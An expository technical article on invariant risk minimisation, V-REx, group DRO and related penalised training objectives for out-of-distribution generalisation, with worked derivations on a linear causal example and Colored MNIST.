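# Invariant risk minimisation, V-REx and RICE as penalised training objectives, and when the penalties fail to enforce invariance

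## Training across environments and the idea of an invariant predictor

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) and RICE are methods for training machine-learning models to keep working when the data change. Each starts from a condition that a dependable model should meet, which is roughly that its predictions rest on relationships that hold everywhere, including outside the data at hand. Each method adds a penalty to an ordinary training objective, and the penalty grows as the model departs from the condition. A model can have a small penalty without meeting the condition, partly because of the set-up that the methods share.

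### Prediction, risk and environments

In supervised prediction, a model f takes an input X, such as a photograph, and predicts a label Y, such as "cow" or "camel". A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) measures how wrong each prediction is. Squared loss, (f(X) − Y)², is the usual choice when Y is a number. Logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, is common when Y has two classes. The risk of a model is its expected loss. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and picks the model with the lowest average loss on them. This makes sense if future examples will come from the same distribution as the training data.

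*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM with a thought experiment in which that assumption fails. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network that has learned to label green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels has a low training error but misclassifies a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, an input feature whose relation to the label changes from one data source to another.

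The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona also measured the problem on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. A classifier they trained on images from ten camera locations had an error rate of 19% on other images from those locations and 41% on images from nine other locations in the same region. When they cropped each image to the animal, both error rates fell, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones, so part of the gap may have little to do with scenery. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, failed on one benchmark of unusual backgrounds mostly by confusing similar classes. A drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that a model relies on the background. But large vision-language models may still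 report an object because its usual background is present, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Arjovsky and colleagues' remedy begins with keeping the data sources apart. An environment e is one such source, with its own distribution over (X, Y), and the risk of a model in that environment is

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

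Suppose that 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on pasture, and 90% in photographs from another. The difference suggests that pasture is not what makes an animal a cow. Pooling equal numbers of cows from both countries hides this difference, leaving only the overall figure of 85%. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this kind of information is routinely lost. The original NIST handwritten digits were collected from different writers under different conditions, but the people who built the popular MNIST dataset from them deliberately shuffled the writers together.

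The goal is a model that does well in environments nobody has sampled yet. Write E_all for the set of all environments of interest, seen and unseen. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk of a model is its risk in the worst of them:

R_OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R_e(f).

ERM can miss this goal for two reasons. If the animal's shape leaves any doubt about the label, because the photograph is blurred or some labels are wrong, the landscape carries extra information and the model with the lowest average loss uses it. More data from the same sources will not change that. If shape fully determines the label, a rule that ignores the landscape can reach zero error, and ERM could in principle find it. It often does not, and Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesises in *Against All Likelihood* that this is because networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most training examples and memorise the exceptions.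 Such a network classifies every training image correctly, including images of cows on beaches, but still misclassifies new ones. Both test problems below isolate the first reason by including noise that makes the spurious feature useful in training.

### Two test problems

The first problem, from Arjovsky and colleagues, is a small linear system. Each environment has a single parameter s, a variance:

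- X1 is Gaussian noise with variance s.
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s.
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1.

X1 causes Y, which causes X2. The training environments have s = 10 and s = 20, and the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 under squared loss.

Within one environment, the best predictor weights X1 and X2 in inverse proportion to their noise variances. Y differs from X1 by noise of variance s and from X2 by noise of variance 1, so the weights are 1/(s + 1) on X1 and s/(s + 1) on X2. These are 1/11 and 10/11 when s = 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 when s = 20.

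A least-squares fit depends only on the averages of X1², X1X2, X2², X1Y and X2Y. In environment s these are s, s, 2s + 1, s and 2s. Each is a linear function of s, so pooling equal amounts of data from both environments gives the same averages as a single environment with s = 15. ERM on the pooled data therefore gives weight 1/16 to X1 and 15/16 to X2.

The size of the incentive is easy to compute. A predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

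R_s = s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b²,

which for the ERM weights comes to 0.92 and 0.96 in the two training environments. Predicting with X1 alone (a = 1, b = 0) has risk 10 and 20. Giving up X2 makes the average training loss sixteen times as large.

Arjovsky and colleagues let E_all contain every modification of the equations for X1 and X2, along with any noise variance for Y up to a fixed maximum. One such environment sets X2 to a million. The ERM predictions are off by more than 900,000 there, while predictions from X1 are as good as before. The only linear predictor with finite OOD risk is a = 1, b = 0, because the error of any other grows without limit as X1 or X2 does.

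The second problem, Colored MNIST, is a classification task on images of handwritten digits, also by Arjovsky and colleagues. They construct each example as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25% to obtain the final label Y.
3. Choose a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap it with a probability that depends on the environment: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

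A classifier that recognises every digit perfectly would be 75% accurate in every environment. One that uses only colour would be 90% and 80% accurate in the two training environments, but 10% accurate in the test environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, a network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, close to the results from using colour alone. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies of the images reached 73.0% on the test environment.

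*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, with every variable equal to −1 or +1. Under squared loss, the ERM predictor outputs about 0.89 when digit and colour are both +1, and −0.31 when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1, so colour decides the sign. In the test environment, its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero and 0.375 for the best predictor that uses only the digit.

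### What an invariant predictor is

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is written w∘Φ, and they call w a classifier even when Y is a number. The model is an invariant predictor across a set of environments if, with Φ held fixed, the same w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment. Fitting a separate classifier to the features Φ in any one of these environments would then do no better than the shared w.

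For squared and logistic loss this condition has a more concrete form. Take any value h of the features. For all the inputs with Φ(X) = h, the classifier must output a single number, w(h). Under squared loss the best number is the average label among those inputs, E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h]. Under logistic loss with labels −1 and +1, the best number is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is that same average. This expression rises strictly with m, so two environments share a best output only if they share m. One classifier can therefore be optimal in environments e and e′ together exactly when

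E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every h that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues state this equivalence, and Kamath and colleagues supply a proof.

The equivalence holds only if the classifier w can be any function; restricting w gives a weaker condition. Values of h that occur in only one environment impose no constraint, so a representation whose values never overlap between environments satisfies the condition automatically. If Φ determines the label with certainty, the best logistic output is infinite and no minimiser exists. Kamath and colleagues handle this case by requiring only that, for any tolerance, some w comes within that tolerance of the optimum in every environment.

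In the linear example, the average of Y given X1 = x is x for every s, so the representation Φ(X) = X1 yields an invariant predictor. The average changes with s if we condition on both variables, where it is (X1 + sX2)/(s + 1), or on X2 alone, where it is sX2/(s + ½). In Colored MNIST, the digit class agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments, while the colour's agreement with the label changes. A representation that discards everything also yields an invariant predictor, which is the constant zero in the linear example and in the two-bit task. Invariance alone is therefore not enough, so IRM minimises total training risk among invariant predictors.

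The condition concerns only the average of Y given the features, so an invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments. In the linear example, Y has variance s around X1, so the invariant predictor's risk is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

### Two earlier approaches

Invariance across environments was already a tool for finding causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds on the fact that the distribution of a target, given all its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on variables other than the target. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of the input variables whether one regression, with one noise distribution, fits all the environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the tests are at level α, the set of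 direct causes passes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, every reported variable is a direct cause. With a single environment, the method has nothing to compare and makes no causal claim.

With p input variables, invariant causal prediction has 2^p subsets to test. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) avoids the full enumeration for linear models, but its method still selects among given variables. Such selection is poorly suited to photographs, where no single pixel causes the label. Invariant causal prediction also requires the noise in Y, as well as its average given the selected inputs, to have the same distribution in every environment. In the linear example the noise changes with s, so even the correct subset, X1 alone, violates the hypothesis under test.

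Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also treats the environments separately, but it minimises the largest of their risks instead of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, motivate this as protection against every mixture of the training groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the largest risk.

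Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, usually matching bird to habitat, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. An ERM model classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO, together with a strong penalty on large network weights, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. The training data included groups that broke the usual pattern, such as 56 waterbirds on land, so the worst-case objective could give them weight.

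The linear example has no such group. X2 predicts Y very well in both training environments, and hence in every mixture of them. A mixture behaves like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so its best weight on X2 lies between 10/11 and 20/21. Group DRO gives X2 a weight of 20/21, because any fixed predictor has at least as high a risk at s = 20 as at s = 10.

| Predictor | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 | Risk, s = 10 and X2 held at 100 |
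|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 8,808 |
| Group DRO | 1/21 | 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 9,089 |
| X1 only (invariant) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Some versions of robust training first subtract a baseline from each environment's risk, so that a noisy environment does not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, the solution moves to the other end of the range, 10/11, and still uses X2. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity conditions, the solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of some weighted average of the training risks. So reweighting the environments cannot remove a feature that helps in all of them. Krueger and colleagues (2020), who introduced V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, therefore call group DRO risk interpolation.

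### Constraints and penalties

To exclude X2, a method has to rule out some predictors that have low training loss. The requirement that excludes them can be written as a constraint or as a penalty. A constrained problem minimises the loss over only the predictors that meet the requirement exactly, which are called feasible. A penalised problem minimises over all predictors, but adds to each one's loss a penalty weight λ multiplied by the amount by which it misses the requirement. A predictor that misses the requirement can therefore still be the solution if its lower loss outweighs the penalty.

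In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of a model that must fit within a device's memory. The constrained version sets the limit in megabytes. The penalised version adds a penalty for each megabyte, so the engineer learns the model's size only after training and often has to retrain with different penalty weights until it fits. In their account, the weight sets the trade-off between loss and the requirement but does not set a particular level of compliance. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning.

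IRM has a constrained form and a penalised form. The constrained form minimises the total training risk over Φ and w, subject to w being optimal on Φ in every training environment. In practice, people train the penalised form, which replaces the constraint with a λ-weighted measure of how far a fixed classifier is from optimal in each environment. In the linear example, a penalty of this kind has to outweigh a sixteenfold difference in training loss.

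## How IRM's constraint becomes a gradient penalty

Written out in full, the constrained form of IRM is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w.

Each constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a minimisation problem of its own. Checking whether a single Φ is feasible would mean training the best classifier for it in every environment, then repeating this each time Φ changes, which can happen thousands of times when training a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turned this two-level problem into IRMv1, a single objective that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. Two of their steps weaken the requirement, because they replace the constraint with a penalty and compare w only with other linear classifiers.

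### Measuring how far a classifier is from optimal

The penalised loss has the general form

Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from the best classifier on Φ in environment e. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w. To find one, Arjovsky and colleagues began with squared loss and linear classifiers, for which the best classifier has a formula. If Φ(X) is a vector of features, the best weights on them in environment e are

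w_e = E_e[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E_e[ΦY].

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e, but it fails on the linear example. Take the features X1 and cX2, and the classifier w = (1, 0), which ignores the second feature. The model then predicts X1 whatever the value of c. If c = 0, w is optimal, since X1 is all there is to use. For any other c, the best classifier uses X2 as well, and it compensates for the scaling by dividing by c: its weights are 1/(s + 1) and s/(c(s + 1)). The squared distance from w is therefore

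(s/(s + 1))² (1 + 1/c²).

With s = 10, the penalty is 1.65 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1, and exactly zero at c = 0, the right answer. Because the penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero, gradient descent would push c away from the right answer. For very large c, the penalty levels off at 0.83. (Arjovsky and colleagues put that limit at zero, but the first weight is still wrong however large c is.) They also tried regularising the regression heavily, but this did not fix the problem.

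The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in the formula for w_e. Without the inverse, the formula becomes the normal equations, E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w = E_e[ΦY], which hold exactly when w is optimal. Arjovsky and colleagues measured how badly w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w − E_e[ΦY]‖².

In the example this is c²s², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

### Fixing the classifier at 1

The new measure, D_lin, can be reduced just by rescaling the features. Multiplying every feature by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but multiplies D_lin by γ². With γ = 1/1000, the penalty falls by a factor of a million.

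Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing w at a non-zero value and training only Φ. This excludes no model, because Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible transformation that would otherwise have been part of w. Φ must now make this fixed w optimal in every environment.

It turns out that w can be as simple as the number 1. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove this as follows. Let v be the vector of weights that the whole model places on the inputs, and let ∇R_e(v) be the gradient of the risk, the vector of its derivatives with respect to those weights. If the risks are convex (bowl-shaped) and differentiable, v splits into a linear Φ and a w that is optimal in every environment exactly when

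v·∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

For one direction of the proof, suppose w is optimal. Changing w moves v within a subspace, so the gradient ∇R_e(v) must be perpendicular to that subspace. The subspace contains v, so v·∇R_e(v) = 0. For the other direction, let Φ have a single feature, the prediction v·X, and let w = 1. Changing w then only rescales v. Since v·∇R_e(v) = 0, the risk has zero slope along v, and by convexity w = 1 is optimal.

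Kamath and colleagues prove a corresponding result for nonlinear Φ under squared and logistic loss. A linear classifier on any number of features admits exactly the same predictors as a single multiplier. These include every invariant predictor, but also some that are not invariant. Scalar IRM is this weakened problem, which requires only that w be the best multiplier of Φ in each environment.

The last step extends the penalty to other losses. Under squared loss, the violation of the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to w. That derivative exists for any differentiable loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues used its square as the penalty. The result is IRMv1:

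minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1].

Φ is now the entire model, and w is a dummy classifier fixed at 1. If Φ has several outputs, w multiplies all of them. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM.

If the loss is convex, the risk is a convex function of w however complicated Φ is, because w only multiplies the outputs. If the derivative is zero at w = 1, no other value of w gives a lower risk. In a two-class network, Φ produces a logit, a score whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the confidence. The penalty is zero if making every prediction more or less confident by a common factor would not lower the loss in any training environment.

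### The linear example solved

For a predictor aX1 + bX2, multiplying by w changes the risk to

R_s = s(1 − w(a + b))² + s(1 − wb)² + w²b².

Half the derivative at w = 1 is the left-hand side of the scalar IRM constraint:

s[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0.

This equation must hold at both s = 10 and s = 20. Subtracting one case from the other leaves ten times the term in square brackets, so that term is zero. Then b² = 0, which reduces the term to a(a − 1), so a is 0 or 1. The only feasible predictors are (0, 0), which always predicts zero, and (1, 0), whose prediction is X1. Their total training risks are 60 and 30, so scalar IRM selects (1, 0), the correct predictor.

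Plotting the equations in the plane of a and b shows why two environments suffice here. The equation for environment s describes an ellipse through the zero predictor and the least-squares fits on X1 alone, on X2 alone and on both variables. The last two fits depend on s, so they lie at different points on the ellipses for s = 10 and s = 20. These two ellipses meet only at (0, 0), the zero predictor, and (1, 0), the fit on X1 alone.

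At the ERM solution, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is +0.59 in the environment with s = 10 and −0.59 in the one with s = 20. Shrinking the predictor slightly would lower the risk in the first environment, and enlarging it slightly would lower the risk in the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why this solution can minimise the pooled risk. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, so each environment contributes 0.34 to the penalty.

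The penalty is also not convex in Φ, as the example shows. Both feasible predictors have zero penalty, but halfway between them, at (½, 0), the derivatives are −5 and −10 and the penalties are 25 and 100. Gradient descent that starts near the zero predictor can get stuck there, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to initialisation.

### One training step

In practice, the risks and their derivatives are estimated by averaging over a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. The minibatch derivative is an unbiased estimate of the true derivative, but its square exceeds the true square on average by the variance of the estimate. Squaring it would therefore give an average penalty above zero even for a predictor that meets the constraint exactly.

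Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying derivative estimates from two independent minibatches of the same environment. Because the estimates are independent, their expected product is the product of their expected values, which is the squared derivative. The sum printed in their paper also has to be divided by the batch size; their sample code takes averages. An individual product can be negative, although the squared derivative it estimates cannot.

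One step of training then goes as follows:

1. For each environment, draw a minibatch, compute Φ(x) for every example, multiply it by w = 1 and compute the losses.
2. Average the losses to estimate the risk.
3. Split the minibatch into two halves. Differentiate the average loss of each half with respect to w, and multiply the two derivatives to estimate the penalty.
4. Add the risk and λ times the penalty, and sum over the environments.
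5. Differentiate the total with respect to the parameters of Φ, and update them. Leave w at 1.

Under squared loss, the derivative in step 3 is the average of 2Φ(x)(Φ(x) − y). Step 5 differentiates this derivative, which standard software does automatically. The sample code, which fits a variant of the linear example, multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which amounts to setting λ = 100,000.

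### The 2019 experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the linear example. X1 and X2 each had ten dimensions, and the three training environments had noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5. The experiment had eight variants, which differed in whether a hidden variable influenced X1, X2 and Y together, whether the method saw only a scrambled mixture of X1 and X2, and whether the noise that changed between environments was in Y or in X2. They chose λ using the training environment with noise level 5.

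The experiments in "Invariant Risk Minimization" measured the error in the weights on the causes of Y and the size of the weights on its effects, which should be zero. The paper reports that IRMv1 was the most accurate method on both measures in all eight variants, and that its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables as causes, so it gave little weight to the effects of Y but had large errors on the causes. The conditions were favourable to IRMv1, since the true relationship was linear and the same in every environment.

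The second test used Colored MNIST and a small network with two hidden layers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75 | 75 |

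IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour, but probably not all of it. Its accuracy fell by four points from training to test, while the greyscale model's fell by half a point. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. For an invariant predictor, the curves for the three environments would coincide. The IRMv1 curves were closer together than those of ERM but separated at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that no method could detect the difference from so small a sample.

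The settings behind the result came from a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021), which reused them. They included a penalty weight of λ ≈ 91,257, a warm-up of 190 steps and 501 passes through the data. Each step used all 25,000 images from each environment. The large penalty applied only after the warm-up, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) explains, so the network had more than a third of its training to learn the colour rule first.

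The timing of the penalty's introduction may matter because of the shape of the objective. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the objective for the two-bit version of the task and finds that it often increases along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. However, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that, with small batches and λ = 1,000,000, a warm-up of 50 passes out of 200 was enough and did not reduce accuracy.

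The 66.9% accuracy shows that, with suitable settings, IRMv1 can find a classifier that mostly ignores colour. It is less clear how someone without test data would find those settings. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from those environments favours a weak penalty. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* uses such data to choose λ, but only from four large values between 10,000 and 100,000.

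### The penalty as total variation

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) connects the penalty to total variation, an older tool from image processing. The total variation of a function is the size of its slope added up over its whole domain, which is zero for a flat function. Noise adds many small slopes, so engineers remove noise from an image by looking for a similar image with lower total variation.

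To apply the idea to IRM, Lai and Wang treat the classifier as a function of the environment, w(e). A change of environment then shows up as a change in w, and an average over environments becomes an average over values of w. Under this reading the IRMv1 penalty is

E_w[|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|²],

a squared form of the total variation of the risk. Environmental differences play the part of noise, and the penalty smooths them out of the risk.

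The total-variation reading depends on the strong assumption that the environment affects the risk only through w. Lai and Wang consider this reasonable because Φ is supposed to extract invariant features. But the linear example violates the assumption even at the correct solution, where Φ is X1 and w is 1 in both environments, yet the risks are 10 and 20. The reading is therefore better taken as an analogy that suggests new penalties than as an explanation of why IRMv1 works.

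The penalty that Lai and Wang derive from it replaces the average of the squared gradients with the square of their average size:

(E_w[|∇_w R(w∘Φ)|])².

The argument for the change is that the risk should be constant across environments except for a few sharp jumps, and unsquared total variation favours functions of this kind. In IRMv1, the original penalty averages the squared gradient norms, which equals the square of the average norm plus the variance of the norms. The new penalty leaves out the variance, so it does not increase when the gradients differ more in size between environments but their average size stays the same. Both penalties are zero only if every gradient is zero. They therefore admit the same predictors when λ is large enough to enforce the constraint, and differ only in how strongly they penalise violations.

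In Lai and Wang's experiments the gains over IRM were mostly small. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.5% at recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, and from 82.3% to 83.3% at predicting incomes from census data. The largest gain was in predicting the prices of newer houses from data on older ones, where the mean squared error fell from 0.82 to 0.44. ERM also had an error of 0.44, so the new penalty only undid the harm that the IRM penalty had caused.

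Lai and Wang also prove that a single fixed λ cannot in general make their penalised objective equivalent to minimising the worst-case risk. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) therefore learn λ during training.

### The constraint as a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives another way to impose IRM's constraint, one that needs neither a penalty weight nor a linear classifier. It sets up a game with one player for each training environment. Each player chooses a classifier on the shared features Φ, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Each player tries to minimise the risk of that average in its own environment. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can lower this risk by changing only its own classifier.

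At an equilibrium, the averaged classifier satisfies the IRM constraint. Suppose there are n players and some classifier w′ would do better than the average in one environment. That environment's player could make the average equal w′ by choosing n·w′ minus the sum of the other players' classifiers. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its classifier, so the average must already be optimal in every environment. Conversely, every invariant predictor corresponds to an equilibrium. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, which holds for linear classifiers and many nonlinear families.

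The linear example shows that the choice of Φ still matters. If Φ passes on both X1 and X2, the optimal average weight on X2 is 10/11 for one player and 20/21 for the other. Each player can always restore its own optimum by choosing a more extreme weight, so there is no equilibrium. If Φ passes on only X1, the optimal weight is 1 for both. Ahuja and colleagues prove that Φ can be the raw input in some cases, but their proof covers only representations that discard nothing, so it does not apply to tasks where Φ has to remove colour.

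Finding an equilibrium is also difficult. Ahuja and colleagues let the players take turns updating their classifiers by gradient descent, but no known method guarantees convergence in such games. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, the model kept alternating between relying heavily on colour and hardly using it. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in a low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This selects the state that depends less on colour, so part of the method's success comes from the stopping rule.

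On the original Colored MNIST task, the game with Φ fixed to the raw input reached 59.9 ± 2.7% test accuracy, the game with a learned Φ reached 49.1 ± 3.4%, and IRMv1 reached 62.8 ± 9.6%. On the clothing images, the game with a learned Φ reached 70.2 ± 1.5%, compared with 55.3 ± 12.4% for IRMv1. IRMv1's large standard deviations mean that its accuracy varied widely between runs on both tasks.

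## How V-REx turns equal risks into a variance penalty

IRM's constraint asks whether another classifier on the same features would do better in some environment. V-REx compares only the risks themselves. With m training environments, its starting point is

minimise Σ_e R_e(f) over f,

subject to: R_1(f) = R_2(f) = … = R_m(f).

V-REx does not need to split the model into Φ and w. It assumes that a spurious feature is more reliable in some environments than in others, so a model that relies on it will have unequal risks. In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, while one that uses only the digit has an error rate of 25% in both.

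### Weights below zero

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* arrives at this constraint by way of group DRO, in which the weights on the training environments add up to 1 and cannot be negative. Krueger and colleagues let them fall as low as −c:

minimise over f the maximum of Σ_e q_e R_e(f), where Σ_e q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ −c.

For any given model, the maximum puts −c on every environment except the worst, which gets the remaining 1 + (m − 1)c. The objective, called minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), is therefore

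max_e R_e + c Σ_e (max R − R_e),

where max R is the largest of the risks. Setting c = 0 gives group DRO. A larger c adds a cost for every environment whose risk is below the worst.

In Colored MNIST, a negative weight can reproduce the test environment from the two training environments. Weighting the environment with 10% colour swaps by −7 and the one with 20% by 8 gives a swap probability of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the same as in the test environment. Mixtures without negative weights only reach probabilities between 10% and 20%. Exchanging the two weights gives −60%, which no real environment can have, but MM-REx guards against that case too.

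Extrapolation only exaggerates changes already in the training data. In the linear example, weights of −c and 1 + c on the environments s = 10 and s = 20 produce an environment with s = 20 + 10c. X2 still follows Y closely in that environment, however large c is.

### From gaps to the variance

V-REx replaces the gaps with the variance of the risks:

minimise Σ_e R_e + λ Var(R_1, …, R_m), where Var = (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)²

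and R̄ is the mean risk. With two environments, MM-REx amounts to the mean risk plus (½ + c)|R_1 − R_2|, while the V-REx penalty is λ(R_1 − R_2)²/4, so one uses the absolute gap and the other its square. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) points out that V-REx does not itself follow from the extrapolation argument. Krueger and colleagues preferred it because it was simpler, more stable and more effective in their experiments. They suspect that the smoother gradient helps: the slope of the squared gap fades as the risks converge, whereas the slope of the absolute gap stays the same size and changes sign abruptly.

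Krueger and colleagues prove that minimising the V-REx objective makes the risks equal in the limit of infinite penalty weight λ. If the largest and smallest of the m risks differ by ε, at least one risk is ε/2 or more from the mean, so the variance is at least ε²/(4m). For any fixed ε > 0, the penalty, λ times the variance, therefore grows without limit as λ increases. This rules out any given predictor with unequal risks once λ is large enough, but the proof does not bound how much the solution's risks differ at a given λ.

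An argument in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) fills that gap. Suppose some predictor has the same risk r in every environment. Its variance is zero, so its objective is mr whatever λ is. The V-REx solution can cost no more than that, and with the usual losses its risks are not negative, so

Var ≤ mr/λ.

Its total risk is also at most mr. The bound shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) applies a theory of phase transitions from physics to such penalties. They predict that V-REx gradually reduces a model's use of a spurious feature but leaves some of it at any finite weight, and their experiments with small networks showed this pattern.

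### Negative weights in the gradient

The gradient of the V-REx objective is that of ERM with a different weight on each environment. Differentiating the variance gives (2/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)(∇R_e − ∇R̄). The deviations R_e − R̄ add up to zero, so the ∇R̄ term drops out, and the full gradient is

Σ_e [1 + (2λ/m)(R_e − R̄)] ∇R_e.

Environments with above-average risk get a weight above 1. The weight turns negative once an environment's risk is more than m/(2λ) below the mean, and gradient descent then pushes that risk up. Suppose two environments have risks of 0.3 and 0.5 and λ = 20. The weights are 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1 and 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The weights always add up to m, so a change that lowers every risk at the same rate lowers the V-REx objective as fast as it lowers the ERM objective.

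Whether raising the lower risk is useful depends on why it is lower. In Colored MNIST, the environment with 10% swaps has the lower risk because colour is more reliable there, so a model that stops using colour will do worse in that environment. Krueger and colleagues accept higher training risks for this reason.

The same mechanism did harm when Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied V-REx to language-model training. Their environments were different wordings of the same task. Some were multiple-choice or true/false questions that a program could mark reliably, and others were open-ended prompts marked by a less reliable model. With one training algorithm, adding V-REx cut the share of safety tasks that the model got right in every wording from 71% to 35%. The share fell from 34% to 7% for moral reasoning, but only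 from 65% to 61% for mathematics, where most answers were easy to check.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the negative weight on the easily marked questions. Their alternative penalises the squared difference between the risk on each open-ended wording and the risk on the easily marked questions, but treats the second risk as a constant when computing the gradient, so the penalty never directly pushes that risk up. With this change, the safety figure rose to 85%. The method requires knowing in advance which environment to trust. In Colored MNIST, trusting the environment with the lowest risk would preserve the model's use of colour.

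### When equal risks identify causes

Under some conditions, equal risks are enough to recover the causal relationship between the inputs and Y. Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal. Both theorems make three assumptions:

1. The inputs include all the direct causes of Y.
2. The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, so Y depends on its causes in the same way everywhere.
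3. The noise is equal, in the sense that the lowest achievable expected loss is the same at every input.

The first theorem covers linear systems with Gaussian noise under squared loss. It requires three environments for each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different constant. The predictor must then have the true causal coefficients, with zero on every variable that is not a direct cause.

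The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and take the last variable in the causal order whose coefficient is wrong. If that coefficient is off by α and an intervention fixes the variable at x, the risk is a quadratic in x with leading term α²x². A quadratic with a nonzero leading coefficient can take the same value at two points but not at three, so equal risks in all three environments require α = 0, which contradicts the assumption that the coefficient is wrong.

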